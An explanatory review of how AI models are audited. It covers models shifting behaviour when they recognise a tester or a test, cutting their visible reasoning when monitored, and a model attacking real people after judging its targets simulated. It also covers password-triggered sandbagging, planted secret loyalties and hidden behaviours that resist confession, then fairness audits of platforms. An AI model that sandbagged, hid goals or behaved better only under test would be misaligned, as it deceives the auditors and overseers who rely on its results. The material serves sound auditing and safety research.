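In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at the non-profit lab Transluce reported in *User awareness in frontier models* that models behave differently depending on who the user seems to be, almost certainly without anyone having designed them to. They worked mainly with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which shows the model a logged-in user's email address. They created 280 user profiles in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented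 members of the American public. They ran each profile through the same four tasks, with about 100 items in each version of a task. The model had to say what it would do in an ethical dilemma and how confident it was that it would do it, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade an answer, and respond to borderline harmful requests.

With the well-known AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident that it would solve the problems. It also graded slightly more harshly. These average shifts are small but far too consistent to be chance, and a few people produced much larger ones. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 5 points. It treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3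 points less often than the public's and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. With the linguist Emily Bender, it was suspicious 14 points more often than with the public and gave substantive help 13 points less often. Claude refused well-known AI people as a group outright about as often as it refused anyone else.

A famous auditor could therefore find a model either more or less permissive than the public does, and couldn't apply a standard correction. When Zhong and colleagues ran all 280 profiles through three of the four tasks on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, safety researchers again produced most of the largest shifts, but Askell ranked only 45th.

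They also compared Askell with ordinary users across 24 models from six families. Confidence fell for 22 models, and the fall was statistically significant for 16. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning (GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases). The latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3% of cases, but their behaviour still shifted. Most of the shift in confidence remained in a separate run with Claude's reasoning switched off.

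These experiments mostly measured models' predictions about themselves and their judgements, and much less their behaviour in critical tasks, so they don't show that any model passes safety tests by recognising the tester. Zhong and colleagues also picked tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot. More clear-cut tasks, such as judging whether a transcript contained cheating, had shown none. For an auditor checking a refusal rate, the error from being recognised is probably a few percentage points on borderline requests. That matters if the developer claims a precise rate, but hardly at all if the model fails half the time.

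Auditors can influence a model's answers without being famous. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that the standard questionnaires, which usually place leading models on the political left, partly measure how models adapt their answers to the questioner's presumed views.

### Recognising a test and behaving differently in it

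A model may also recognise the test itself, which researchers call evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) in 96% of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

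The 96% figure shows that this test made the model suspicious nearly every time. It doesn't show that the model was convinced, or that it would have acted differently without the suspicion. It also doesn't show how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use. If that rate were also 96%, the suspicion would not help the model tell tests from real work.

Researchers have to change what a model believes while keeping the task the same to find out whether awareness changes its behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did this at OpenAI with tests of how models respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved its success rate in opposite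 directions. All six of their models also did worse in the tests than in similar decisions in real use, so an outsider who assumed that models always behave better in tests would have misread the results.

Other experiments have found the more worrying pattern, in which models behave better when they recognise a test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that suppressing models' awareness of being tested made covert harmful behaviour more common, and that adding awareness made it less common. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a test that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's cheating rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice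 calls the work tentative, and the comparison rests on a single test. The sentence also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding better than it first appears.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. During one of the UK institute's hacking evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

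Developers can look inside the model for the effect of recognising a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which reports that readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of automated audit transcripts. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. These figures come closer to measuring an effect than the 96% does, but cheema complains that the card gives almost no estimate of how the choices changed, or in which direction.

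An outsider can't take such readings, and a model's written reasoning, where an outsider can see it, is a poor substitute. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have noticed fewer tests or only mentioned fewer. 凤凰网科技 adds that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, and that OpenAI's agents write markedly less reasoning once they learn they are being monitored. In *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts*, an independent researcher ran six models about 32,000 times and found that test-like wording in the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than anything the models wrote about being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, concludes that outside evaluators need white-box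 access to deal with test awareness that models don't mention.

### Testing a model unobserved

Auditors with only query access can still make their tests harder to recognise, most easily by using ordinary accounts. An auditor who logs in to Claude Code with an address at a well-known safety organisation reveals that affiliation to the model before asking anything. Zhong and colleagues saw the same general pattern of shifts when the email address was the only clue. Using a neutral address, an empty memory and plain folder names removes most of these signals, though models can identify some authors from their writing style alone.

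Using an ordinary account doesn't help if the prompt looks like a test. Prompts drawn from real traffic are better. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, models suspected a test about as often as they do in real use, which was not true of traditional evaluations. Outsiders can also build realistic simulations, as Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* with a coding job whose transcripts models could barely tell from real ones. But they needed real transcripts to check this, and *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that validating any measure of evaluation awareness requires deployment data, which most outsiders don't have. Public chat collections are only a partial substitute because, as OpenAI notes, people now use AI quite differently from a few years ago, and old conversations may not provoke the same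 failures.

Keeping the date of a test secret stops a developer from tightening its filters just for the week of the test. It would not have stopped Volkswagen, whose test-detecting software was always running, and it does not stop a model from recognising a test by its content. Repeat tests catch changes made after an audit if the auditor holds some prompts back each time. If a model does much better on prompts the developer has already seen than on fresh ones of the same kind, the developer has probably corrected the answers to those prompts without fixing the underlying flaw.

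Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that test environments can't be trusted alone. He said auditors also need a way to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is not convinced by sampling random interactions, because it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

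Steinhardt's objection is right about any record of what users already do. If a model would help someone build a new kind of weapon but nobody has yet asked it to, records of ordinary conversations will not show this. An auditor has to invent the situation, which makes the model more likely to recognise it as a test. Chiodo's method can still help auditors find out how far to trust invented tests. An auditor could measure a common behaviour, such as refusing harmless medical questions, both in a declared test and in natural-looking chats from ordinary accounts. If the two rates differ, the declared test is a poor guide even to everyday behaviour. If they agree, the auditor has some reason to trust the test on that behaviour, but much less reason to trust it on a rare and dangerous one, where a model has more cause to suspect a test.

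## Experiments with deliberately planted flaws

Auditors who avoid being recognized can still miss flaws in a model, and with a real model nobody knows how many they missed. Some researchers therefore plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors to find it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count missed flaws and false alarms.

### The dispute over query-only audits

Planted flaws can help settle a dispute between a group of academics and a working auditor. Casper and colleagues raise five objections to audits that rely on queries alone. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter. They can't study the parts of a system, such as its filters, separately. Audit results can mislead, because a system may pass statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. Explanations of a model's decisions are often wrong when they rest only on its outputs. Queries also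 offer little help in fixing problems.

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who runs an algorithm-auditing company, answered each objection in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She argues that auditors should determine whether something is going wrong, and that the people who fix it should find out why. Auditors who also did the fixing would have a conflict of interest. She accepts that queries can't isolate a system's parts, explain its decisions or guide repairs, but she doesn't consider these to be flaws in an audit. How a system reasons doesn't matter to her as long as it consistently passes a good set of tests. She also denies that auditors have to guess at inputs, because her own audits use all the historical records she can get of how a system treated real people.

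Those records go well beyond query access. They are a form of outside-the-box access, since companies hand them over voluntarily or because a regulator insists. They also solve the sampling problem, because they come from the population the auditor cares about. An outsider with an ordinary chatbot account has nothing comparable. O'Neil's method suits harms that appear across thousands of past decisions, such as worse treatment of black patients, but not dangerous requests that nobody has made yet. Her reply is a good defence of auditing from outcome data, but it gives much less support to an auditor who has only queries. It also does not establish that "whether" and "why" are always separate questions.

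### A contest over hidden ability

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested that separation with a contest run by the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of about the same size had to identify which were sandbagging.

Two of the models, codenamed Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. The red team started with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and trained both to imitate a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of test. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its password was an indent of two spaces instead of the usual four in the list of available tools. The rules required a sandbagger to score at least ten percentage points higher with its password on at least one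 test, which showed that it still had the ability.

The other three models were honest, but the red team had made them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. Yew was the weak Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing, added to make it look like a larger model.

The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. Because of the probes, this phase was not strictly query-only, but the team relied mostly on transcripts and prompts. It classified only one of the five models correctly, identifying Oak as deceptive. It also accused all three honest models of deception with more than 90% confidence, and concluded that only Cedar, the other deceptive model, was fit to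 deploy.

Cedar's wrong answers looked like the honest mistakes of a weaker model because the red team had trained it on such mistakes. The blue team also tried a range of system prompts, expecting a sandbagger to improve more than an honest model would. But honest models improved too, sometimes in response to text unrelated to the task, and Cedar improved less than Yew did. The blue team also grew suspicious of Yew for repeating commands that had already failed, although it had a trusted copy of Llama-3.1-8B to compare against, which was the same model as Yew apart from the padding.

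O'Neil's distinction fails here because Cedar and a truly weak model give the same kinds of answers and differ only in why they score badly. An auditor who leaves the "why" to the engineers can't check a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It trained a suspect model repeatedly on a single correct solution to a test, written by a stronger model, and then ran the test again. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team correctly flagged it. The team also dropped its accusation against Maple. But it lowered its suspicion of Oak, because it ran out of time before it could try the method on the hacking exercises. It ended up classifying two of the five models correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

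After the contest, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one hacking demonstration, and its score rose by about 35 points. The password had raised it by only 13, so the training did more than restore the performance Oak was hiding. Honest models sometimes improved too, including Baobab, which gained ten points on difficult science questions. That gain kept the blue team convinced that Baobab was sandbagging. Training on a demonstration is therefore better at restoring hidden performance than at proving that a model hid it. That may be enough for estimating a capability ceiling, since an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be needs the restored score more than proof of whether the model was honest.

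A practice round with simpler models shows how much these results depend on the red team's skill. The blue team spent 40 person-hours and used transcripts to catch one of two sandbaggers, with no false alarms. Those sandbaggers were trained on examples of a model following an instruction to do badly. Their mistakes looked more deliberate, and the honest models had no odd behaviors.

The contest had only one blue team and ten models over both rounds, so it can't establish a general detection rate. The red team also trained the concealment in directly, as a dishonest developer might. A model that began sandbagging on its own might reveal this in its written reasoning, or might resist training better than Cedar did.

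### Looking for traces of concealed knowledge

The blue team knew which tests the models might be failing on purpose. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) asked whether an auditor could tell that a model was hiding something without knowing what it was hiding. They trained some models and prompted others to conceal what they knew about a topic such as athletes, wars or philosophy. Then they had the models write short stories on unrelated themes and trained a classifier to distinguish concealing models from honest ones using only the stories.

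The classifier detected concealment by training with about 98% accuracy and concealment by instruction with 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Training had made the models repetitive and less fluent. Instructions did not have this effect, and the traces they left were fainter in larger models. The classifiers did no better than chance at detecting concealment by instruction in Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, even when trained on outputs from the model being audited.

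The 98% seems to conflict with the case of Cedar, whose concealment also came from training. The difference is probably that Cedar learned to copy a real, fluent model, whereas Ashok and colleagues used methods designed to make a model forget. The failure with instructions is more worrying for outsiders, because any developer can add a hidden instruction to a model it hosts without retraining it. An auditor with the weights could run the model without the instruction, but one who can only query the service can't.

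### A loyalty that appears only to the right user

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open Chinese model, a secret loyalty to one politician. They trained the models to encourage violence or sabotage on his behalf, but only when the user already held extreme views that would benefit him. The training data also included thousands of near misses in which the model refused, such as conversations with a peaceful supporter or with an extremist who favoured someone else. In new conversations with extremists who favoured the politician, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time. It appeared in at most one in 40 conversations with a non-extremist supporter and at most one in 100 about a different politician.

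The auditors worked at five levels of knowledge. At the first, they knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, they also knew that the objective might be a secret loyalty. At the third, they knew what kind of user would activate it, but not the politician it served. At the fourth, they knew the politician but not the kind of user, and at the fifth they knew both. At each level they used five fixed techniques, including asking the model outright, starting its answer for it, and letting it write the user's side of the conversation. Each technique produced 30 answers from each model.

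At the first three levels, no technique detected the loyalty in any model. Once the auditors knew who the politician was, the best result was 17%, or five answers in 30, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly. Most other combinations did worse, and many still found nothing. The samples are small, so finding nothing in 30 answers rules out only detection rates above about 9.5%, and the true limit is higher because the 30 answers came from ten prompts. Even so, a technique that works less than one time in ten is a poor way to look for something the auditor has no other reason to suspect.

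Once the auditor had full knowledge of the planted loyalty, the problem became false positives. Lamerton and Roger used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, to play angry supporters of the politician. People who read the transcripts found the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main trained models. But they found loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of conversations with the smallest model before it was trained to be loyal, apparently because it went along with extreme requests no matter whom they favoured.

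The remedy is to repeat the test with other politicians. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the fixed techniques drew out loyal behaviour 18% of the time for the right politician and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. This works if the auditor has a short list of suspects. Testing 50 possible beneficiaries under 20 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 20,000 conversations, and someone would have to judge them all.

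Access to the training data made the search much easier. Lamerton and Roger mixed the loyalty examples into ordinary conversations and drew 100 at random. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate how concerning each one was, without telling it about the politician. When one training conversation in eight promoted the loyalty, five of the seven top-rated conversations were loyalty examples. When one in 32 did, one of the three top-rated conversations was a loyalty example, which is still enough to make an auditor look further. A more careful attacker could disguise the examples, though, and Lamerton and Roger cite research on how to do so.

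The experiment used small models and no methods that read activations, so it can't show whether access to the weights would have helped. The loyalty also appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in ones resembling the training data, and some of the audits may have failed because the behaviour didn't occur when it should have.

### AuditBench

The largest of these experiments directly compares query tools with internal ones. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show in almost any conversation. Others appear only in a particular setting, as with one model that gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and another that quietly favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy. All the models were also trained not to confess to their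 behaviours.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, wrote up to 25,000 tokens (fragments of text) and then offered ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. An AI grader counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right. The auditor made 16 attempts for each combination of tool and model.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
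| Chat plus summaries of conversations held by Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat plus mass-produced prefilled answers | 51.6% |
| Chat plus mass-produced "user" messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat plus mass-produced raw text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

A prefilled answer begins the model's reply with words the auditor chose. Raw text completion removes the chat format, so the model continues a piece of text. When the agent had to operate simple versions of these tools alone, it succeeded in about 35% of attempts, the same as with chat, partly because it often ignored the tools. It did better when a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the tool, ran them all and gave the agent the results.

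No tool that used the model's internals matched the three best query tools. Some of these internal tools gave clues to the right answer, but the agent didn't follow them up. One revealed that a model was representing programming contest formats. This was a strong clue because the model's flaw was writing code that cheated on test cases, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The honesty tool was counterproductive because it made models report faults they didn't have, which the agent then wasted time investigating.

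The averages combine results that varied greatly with how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the flaw. They taught it to half the models through invented documents describing the behaviour and to the other half through example conversations. They also trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. Against models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training, mass-produced text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time, and internal tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. Against models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group's flaws are more like real flaws in future models, so neither the 58% nor the internal tools' poor performance should count as a general result.

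### An audit of medical prediction models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) report much greater success with queries. They used records from a large clinical trial to train eight models to predict whether stroke patients would die or become dependent on others. They then made 24 flawed copies of these models. Some underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of an established risk factor such as age, and the rest predicted a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

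GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each. It could submit any patient data and receive a model's prediction, but it couldn't see inside the models and didn't know which ones had flaws. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models, or 96%. All three misses were on one model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the 72 runs amount to only 24 independent cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%.

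Astra also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of these reports, and 60% failed a test that they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but smaller than the test's threshold, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something that a further check couldn't find in the model. On flawed models, Astra nearly always listed the planted flaw first, which would help a reader with limited time. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on models with no planted flaw, so someone who received only its report would have trouble telling a sound model from a faulty one. As Liu and Yang point out, checking each report with further queries takes few resources, and a program can do it.

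A script that the researchers wrote for comparison found all 24 flaws, also through queries alone. They knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it and gave it a list of established risk factors. Astra had no such list, but its prompt named the three kinds of flaw to look for, so the experiment doesn't show what Astra would find if nobody told it what might be wrong.

Liu and Yang also let Astra read the weights of two clean neural networks and asked it to write a formula imitating each one. The formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions when Astra had the weights and 94.7% when it had only queries. The weights therefore barely helped Astra describe what a small network does. Astra didn't get the weights of any flawed model, so the study didn't test whether they would have helped it find a flaw.

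### Why the success rates differ so much

The success rate with query access was 96% in one experiment and 0% in another, mostly because the experimenters planted different flaws and defined success differently.

| Experiment | When the flaw shows | What counted as success | Did false alarms count against the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | In tests, unless the prompt contains a password | Sorting five models into sandbaggers and honest ones | Yes |
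| Lamerton and Roger | When an extremist user favours one politician | Drawing out the loyalty or an admission of it | No, but people removed false detections by hand |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | From almost every conversation to a few special settings | One correct guess in ten | No |
| Liu and Yang | For between 1% and 96% of patients, depending on the flaw | Locating the flaw in a list of problems | No, but they reported false alarms separately |

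How often a flaw shows probably matters most. The subgroups in the medical models contained 6% to 13% of patients, so a few hundred queries about typical patients would include dozens of affected ones. Each model also took only 25 inputs and returned an exact number. Astra could send a large batch of imaginary patients at once and change one input at a time. A chatbot accepts any text and returns text that someone has to interpret. If only one conversation in a million involves an extremist who supports the politician in question, a few thousand random queries would almost certainly miss the loyalty. The proofs about black-box testing describe this kind of hidden trigger, although Lamerton and Roger produced theirs with ordinary training and no cryptography.

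AuditBench's results are a mixture of the two. Using only chat, the agent identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, because the concern showed in the model's ordinary answers. The agent rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic's staff, which appears only when a user claims to work there.

Counting ten guesses as one attempt also makes auditing look easier than it is. An auditor that published ten accusations against a developer, nine of them false, would soon lose its credibility. AuditBench gives the agent no models without planted flaws, so the agent never has to decide that nothing is wrong. The sandbagging contest did require that decision, and three of the blue team's four mistakes in the first phase were false alarms.

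The three best tools in AuditBench query the model without exposing its internals. But many public services don't let customers prefill an answer, remove the chat format or have the model write the user's messages, so the 35.5% for ordinary chat is more relevant to an outsider testing a commercial chatbot. That figure might rise with a stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5, which was well behind the best models of late 2026. It might also fall if the model recognised the test, which AuditBench wasn't designed to measure.

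### When internal access revealed what queries missed

Casper and colleagues said a system could pass discrimination tests and still reason in a biased way. They had in mind biases that a model picks up unaided, and none of the flaws described so far was of that kind. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, looked for such biases in open models. They found the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept such as gender, pushed the activations along it and recorded how the model's decisions changed.

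One task was to judge whether 1,000 loan applicants were good or bad credit risks. The usual query test changes only the stated gender in each application. In that test, Llama-3.1-8B rated men as bad risks only 0.7 percentage points more often than women. Pushing the model's activations from female towards male produced a shift of about five points. An auditor who relied on the usual test would have cleared a model that was quite sensitive to gender.

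Cyberey and colleagues then improved the query test by replacing the applicants' stated gender with first names. With names that belong almost entirely to one sex, the gap grew to 4.3 points, close to the internal measurement. With a broader set that included less distinctive names, it was only about half a point. The bias had been detectable from outside, but only by a tester who thought to use strongly gendered names.

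This partly supports both sides of the dispute. Casper and colleagues were right that a system can pass a reasonable test and still be biased, and the internal measurement showed that a better test was worth looking for. But O'Neil asks for a set of tests, and a set that included names would have caught the problem. Records of real applicants might also have caught it, if the lender's model had seen their names.

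The internal measurements are not fully reliable either. In another task, models had to decide whether to convict a defendant from a short statement in one of two dialects of English. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, changing the dialect moved the conviction rate by about three points. Steering the model towards its representation of black speakers gave a score of nearly 20 points, but this fell to under five when Cyberey and colleagues derived the steering direction from a different set of texts. Stating the defendant's race outright moved the rate by about 15 points in the opposite direction, with more convictions for white defendants. The two internal measurements at least agreed on the direction, while the query tests did not. But nobody found a query test for this task that confirmed the larger internal score, so it is unclear how much bias a real defendant would face.

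### When internal evidence made reports worse

Auditors can also misuse internal evidence, as *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) shows. Yoo had a small AI model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write 600 audit reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies under ten conditions. In some conditions the model received notes on the passage itself, and in others it received readings from inside a second small model that had processed the passage. Human reviewers scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5.

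Reports based on the internal readings were almost as accurate as those based on ordinary notes (4.60 against 4.68), but the reviewers found their claims much less closely tied to the text (3.25 against 4.52). The reports based on internal readings also scored worse for misuse of evidence (2.50 against 1.00, where lower is better). Part of that gap comes from the measure itself, because a report without internal readings cannot misuse them.

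In the most telling test, the auditor received internal readings from a different passage and cited them almost as often as the correct ones. In 39 of 60 cases, its report was largely right about the policy but relied heavily on irrelevant evidence. Only three of those 39 reports warned that the evidence might be weak, and a reader would have found most of the 39 convincing.

Yoo's task was to interpret a written policy, and it is doubtful that readings from inside a model help with that. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether such readings help to find flaws in models. It does show that an AI auditor can cite internal evidence without understanding it. When the auditor received both the notes and the readings, its reports were as well grounded as with the notes alone, and reviewers found them slightly more useful. But that version also contained far more material, so the improvement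 may not come from the combination itself.

### Access to the weights, or knowing what to look for

Across these experiments, knowing roughly what flaw to look for often helped more than seeing the model's internals. Liu and Yang's script was not intelligent and could not see the model's weights, but it found every flaw because its writers knew which three kinds to expect. Knowing the politician's name raised detection of the secret loyalty from zero to as much as 17%. Cyberey and colleagues needed only first names to expose most of the bias in the credit model.

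The best tools in AuditBench also worked largely by giving the agent ideas about what to test. One model favoured Anthropic's staff. When the agent had it write the user's messages, the imaginary users began to say they worked at Anthropic. The agent then used ordinary chat to test how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on models with the weaker training against confession. An internal tool similarly pointed the agent towards AI regulation and raised its success against a model with a hidden bias on that subject from one attempt in 16 to eight. Mass-produced prefilled answers raised it to 15.

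Outsiders have few ways to get such leads, because the developer tends to have the best ones. A monitor that had not been told about the politician found the secret loyalty by looking through the training data. Casper and colleagues similarly argue for giving auditors the developer's internal test results, which show where problems have already appeared and which areas nobody has examined. Queries are often enough to confirm a specific suspicion, provided the auditor also runs comparisons like the ones with other politicians.

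Hidden ability is the exception. The blue team in the sandbagging contest knew what to look for and which tests to examine, and it still judged Cedar the safest of the five models. Reading the activations gave a correct warning about Cedar, but the team couldn't tell it from the false ones and set it aside. The team changed its mind only after training raised Cedar's scores. An auditor checking a claim that a model can't do something dangerous therefore needs permission to train the model and at least one correct solution to the task being checked. Training on other tasks would not have exposed Oak, which hid only its hacking ability.

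## Fairness audits of online platforms

People who audit online platforms for discrimination usually know what they are looking for, unlike most of the auditors in the planted-flaw experiments. For more than a decade, they have tested, mostly from outside, whether search engines, advertising systems and face-analysis services treat one group differently from another.

### The paired test

In a paired test, researchers present a decision-maker with two applicants who are alike except for one trait, such as race. According to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the method in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common version, researchers send employers two equally good CVs and randomly assign one the name Emily and the other Lakisha. Other researchers send trained testers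 to apply in person, but two people always differ in more than race, so the cause of any difference in treatment is less certain.

Suppose researchers send employers 1,000 pairs of CVs, with a white-sounding name on one CV in each pair. In 60 pairs only the applicant with the white-sounding name gets an interview, in 30 only the other applicant does, and in 910 the employer treats both alike. If the names made no difference, the 90 pairs with unequal treatment should split about evenly. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 only about twice in a thousand experiments. The researchers don't have to decide who deserved an interview, because they made the two applicants in each pair equally qualified.

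The early housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general. An audit of Google or Facebook targets one company, and Sandvig and colleagues expected such companies to resist. But auditors can test the same platform with thousands of matched pairs, which no single landlord would tolerate.

### Five ways to audit a platform

Sandvig and colleagues described five designs:

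| Design | What the researchers do | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Read the platform's algorithm | Which rules the programmers wrote | The effects also depend on data that the code doesn't contain |
| User survey | Ask users what the platform showed them, or collect their records | What different groups of real users receive | Can't isolate the cause, and people misremember |
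| Scraping | Send automated requests and save the results | What the platform returns to those requests | No random assignment, so causes stay uncertain, and it may be illegal |
| Fake accounts | Run programs that pose as users with different traits | Whether a trait changes the result | Involves deception and carries similar legal risks |
| Recruited users | Pay or enlist people to perform set tasks | Much the same as fake accounts | Costs more |

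Sandvig and colleagues did not think that reading the code would settle much. When Reddit published part of its ranking algorithm, expert programmers disagreed in public about what it did, and some fed it data to find out. The researchers thought the most promising audit design was to recruit users, largely because a US law against unauthorised computer access might make it a crime to have a program pose as a user, but probably not to pay a person to do the same thing.

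In *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020) used fake accounts with online profiles that suggested a particular race or gender. They had to train and verify each profile before using it, because a fake user tests for discrimination only if the platform infers the intended race or gender.

In a larger audit of this kind, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) ran 323 experiments with fake accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia before the election. They had each account watch videos favouring one party and then recorded what TikTok recommended. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos, which received about 7.5% more from the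 opposing side.

The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the videos' views, likes and comments. That makes popularity a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show why TikTok's system favoured Republican videos. Real people also skip videos, search and follow friends, so the figures describe the fake accounts' feeds better than the average voter's.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

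In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They first built a fairer test, because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard set of photographs and 86.2% of another. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and classified each person's skin type on a scale that dermatologists use. Then they submitted the photographs to services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company.

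| Service | Overall error | Error on darker-skinned women | Error on lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

A customer who saw only Microsoft's overall figure would not have known that the service failed on one darker-skinned woman in five. The photographs showed different people and could differ in lighting, pose or hairstyle as well as skin tone, so the test was not paired and could not show exactly why the programs failed. But it did show that they failed far more often on one group, which was enough to refute any claim that they worked equally well for everyone.

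*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) examined whether publicity from the first audit had changed anything. All three companies named in that audit had released new versions of their systems within seven months. Their error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points on darker-skinned women and by 5.72 to 8.3 points overall. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Amazon's service misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%.

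The contrast suggests that naming the companies prompted them to improve, but there were no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, so it is unknown how much those two had improved without being named. The follow-up also reused the original audit's photographs. The named companies knew about these and may have improved more on them than on other faces. Using new photographs would have tested this.

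### How outsiders isolated Facebook's choices

An advert can reach mostly men because the advertiser asked for men, because women cost more to reach, because men click on it more, or because the platform predicts that men will like it. Only the last is the platform's own judgement. In 2019 the US housing department sued Facebook for discrimination, and Facebook replied that the department had no evidence that its delivery system was responsible. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested whether the delivery system was responsible by spending over $8,500 on hundreds of adverts and using the audience statistics that Facebook gives every customer.

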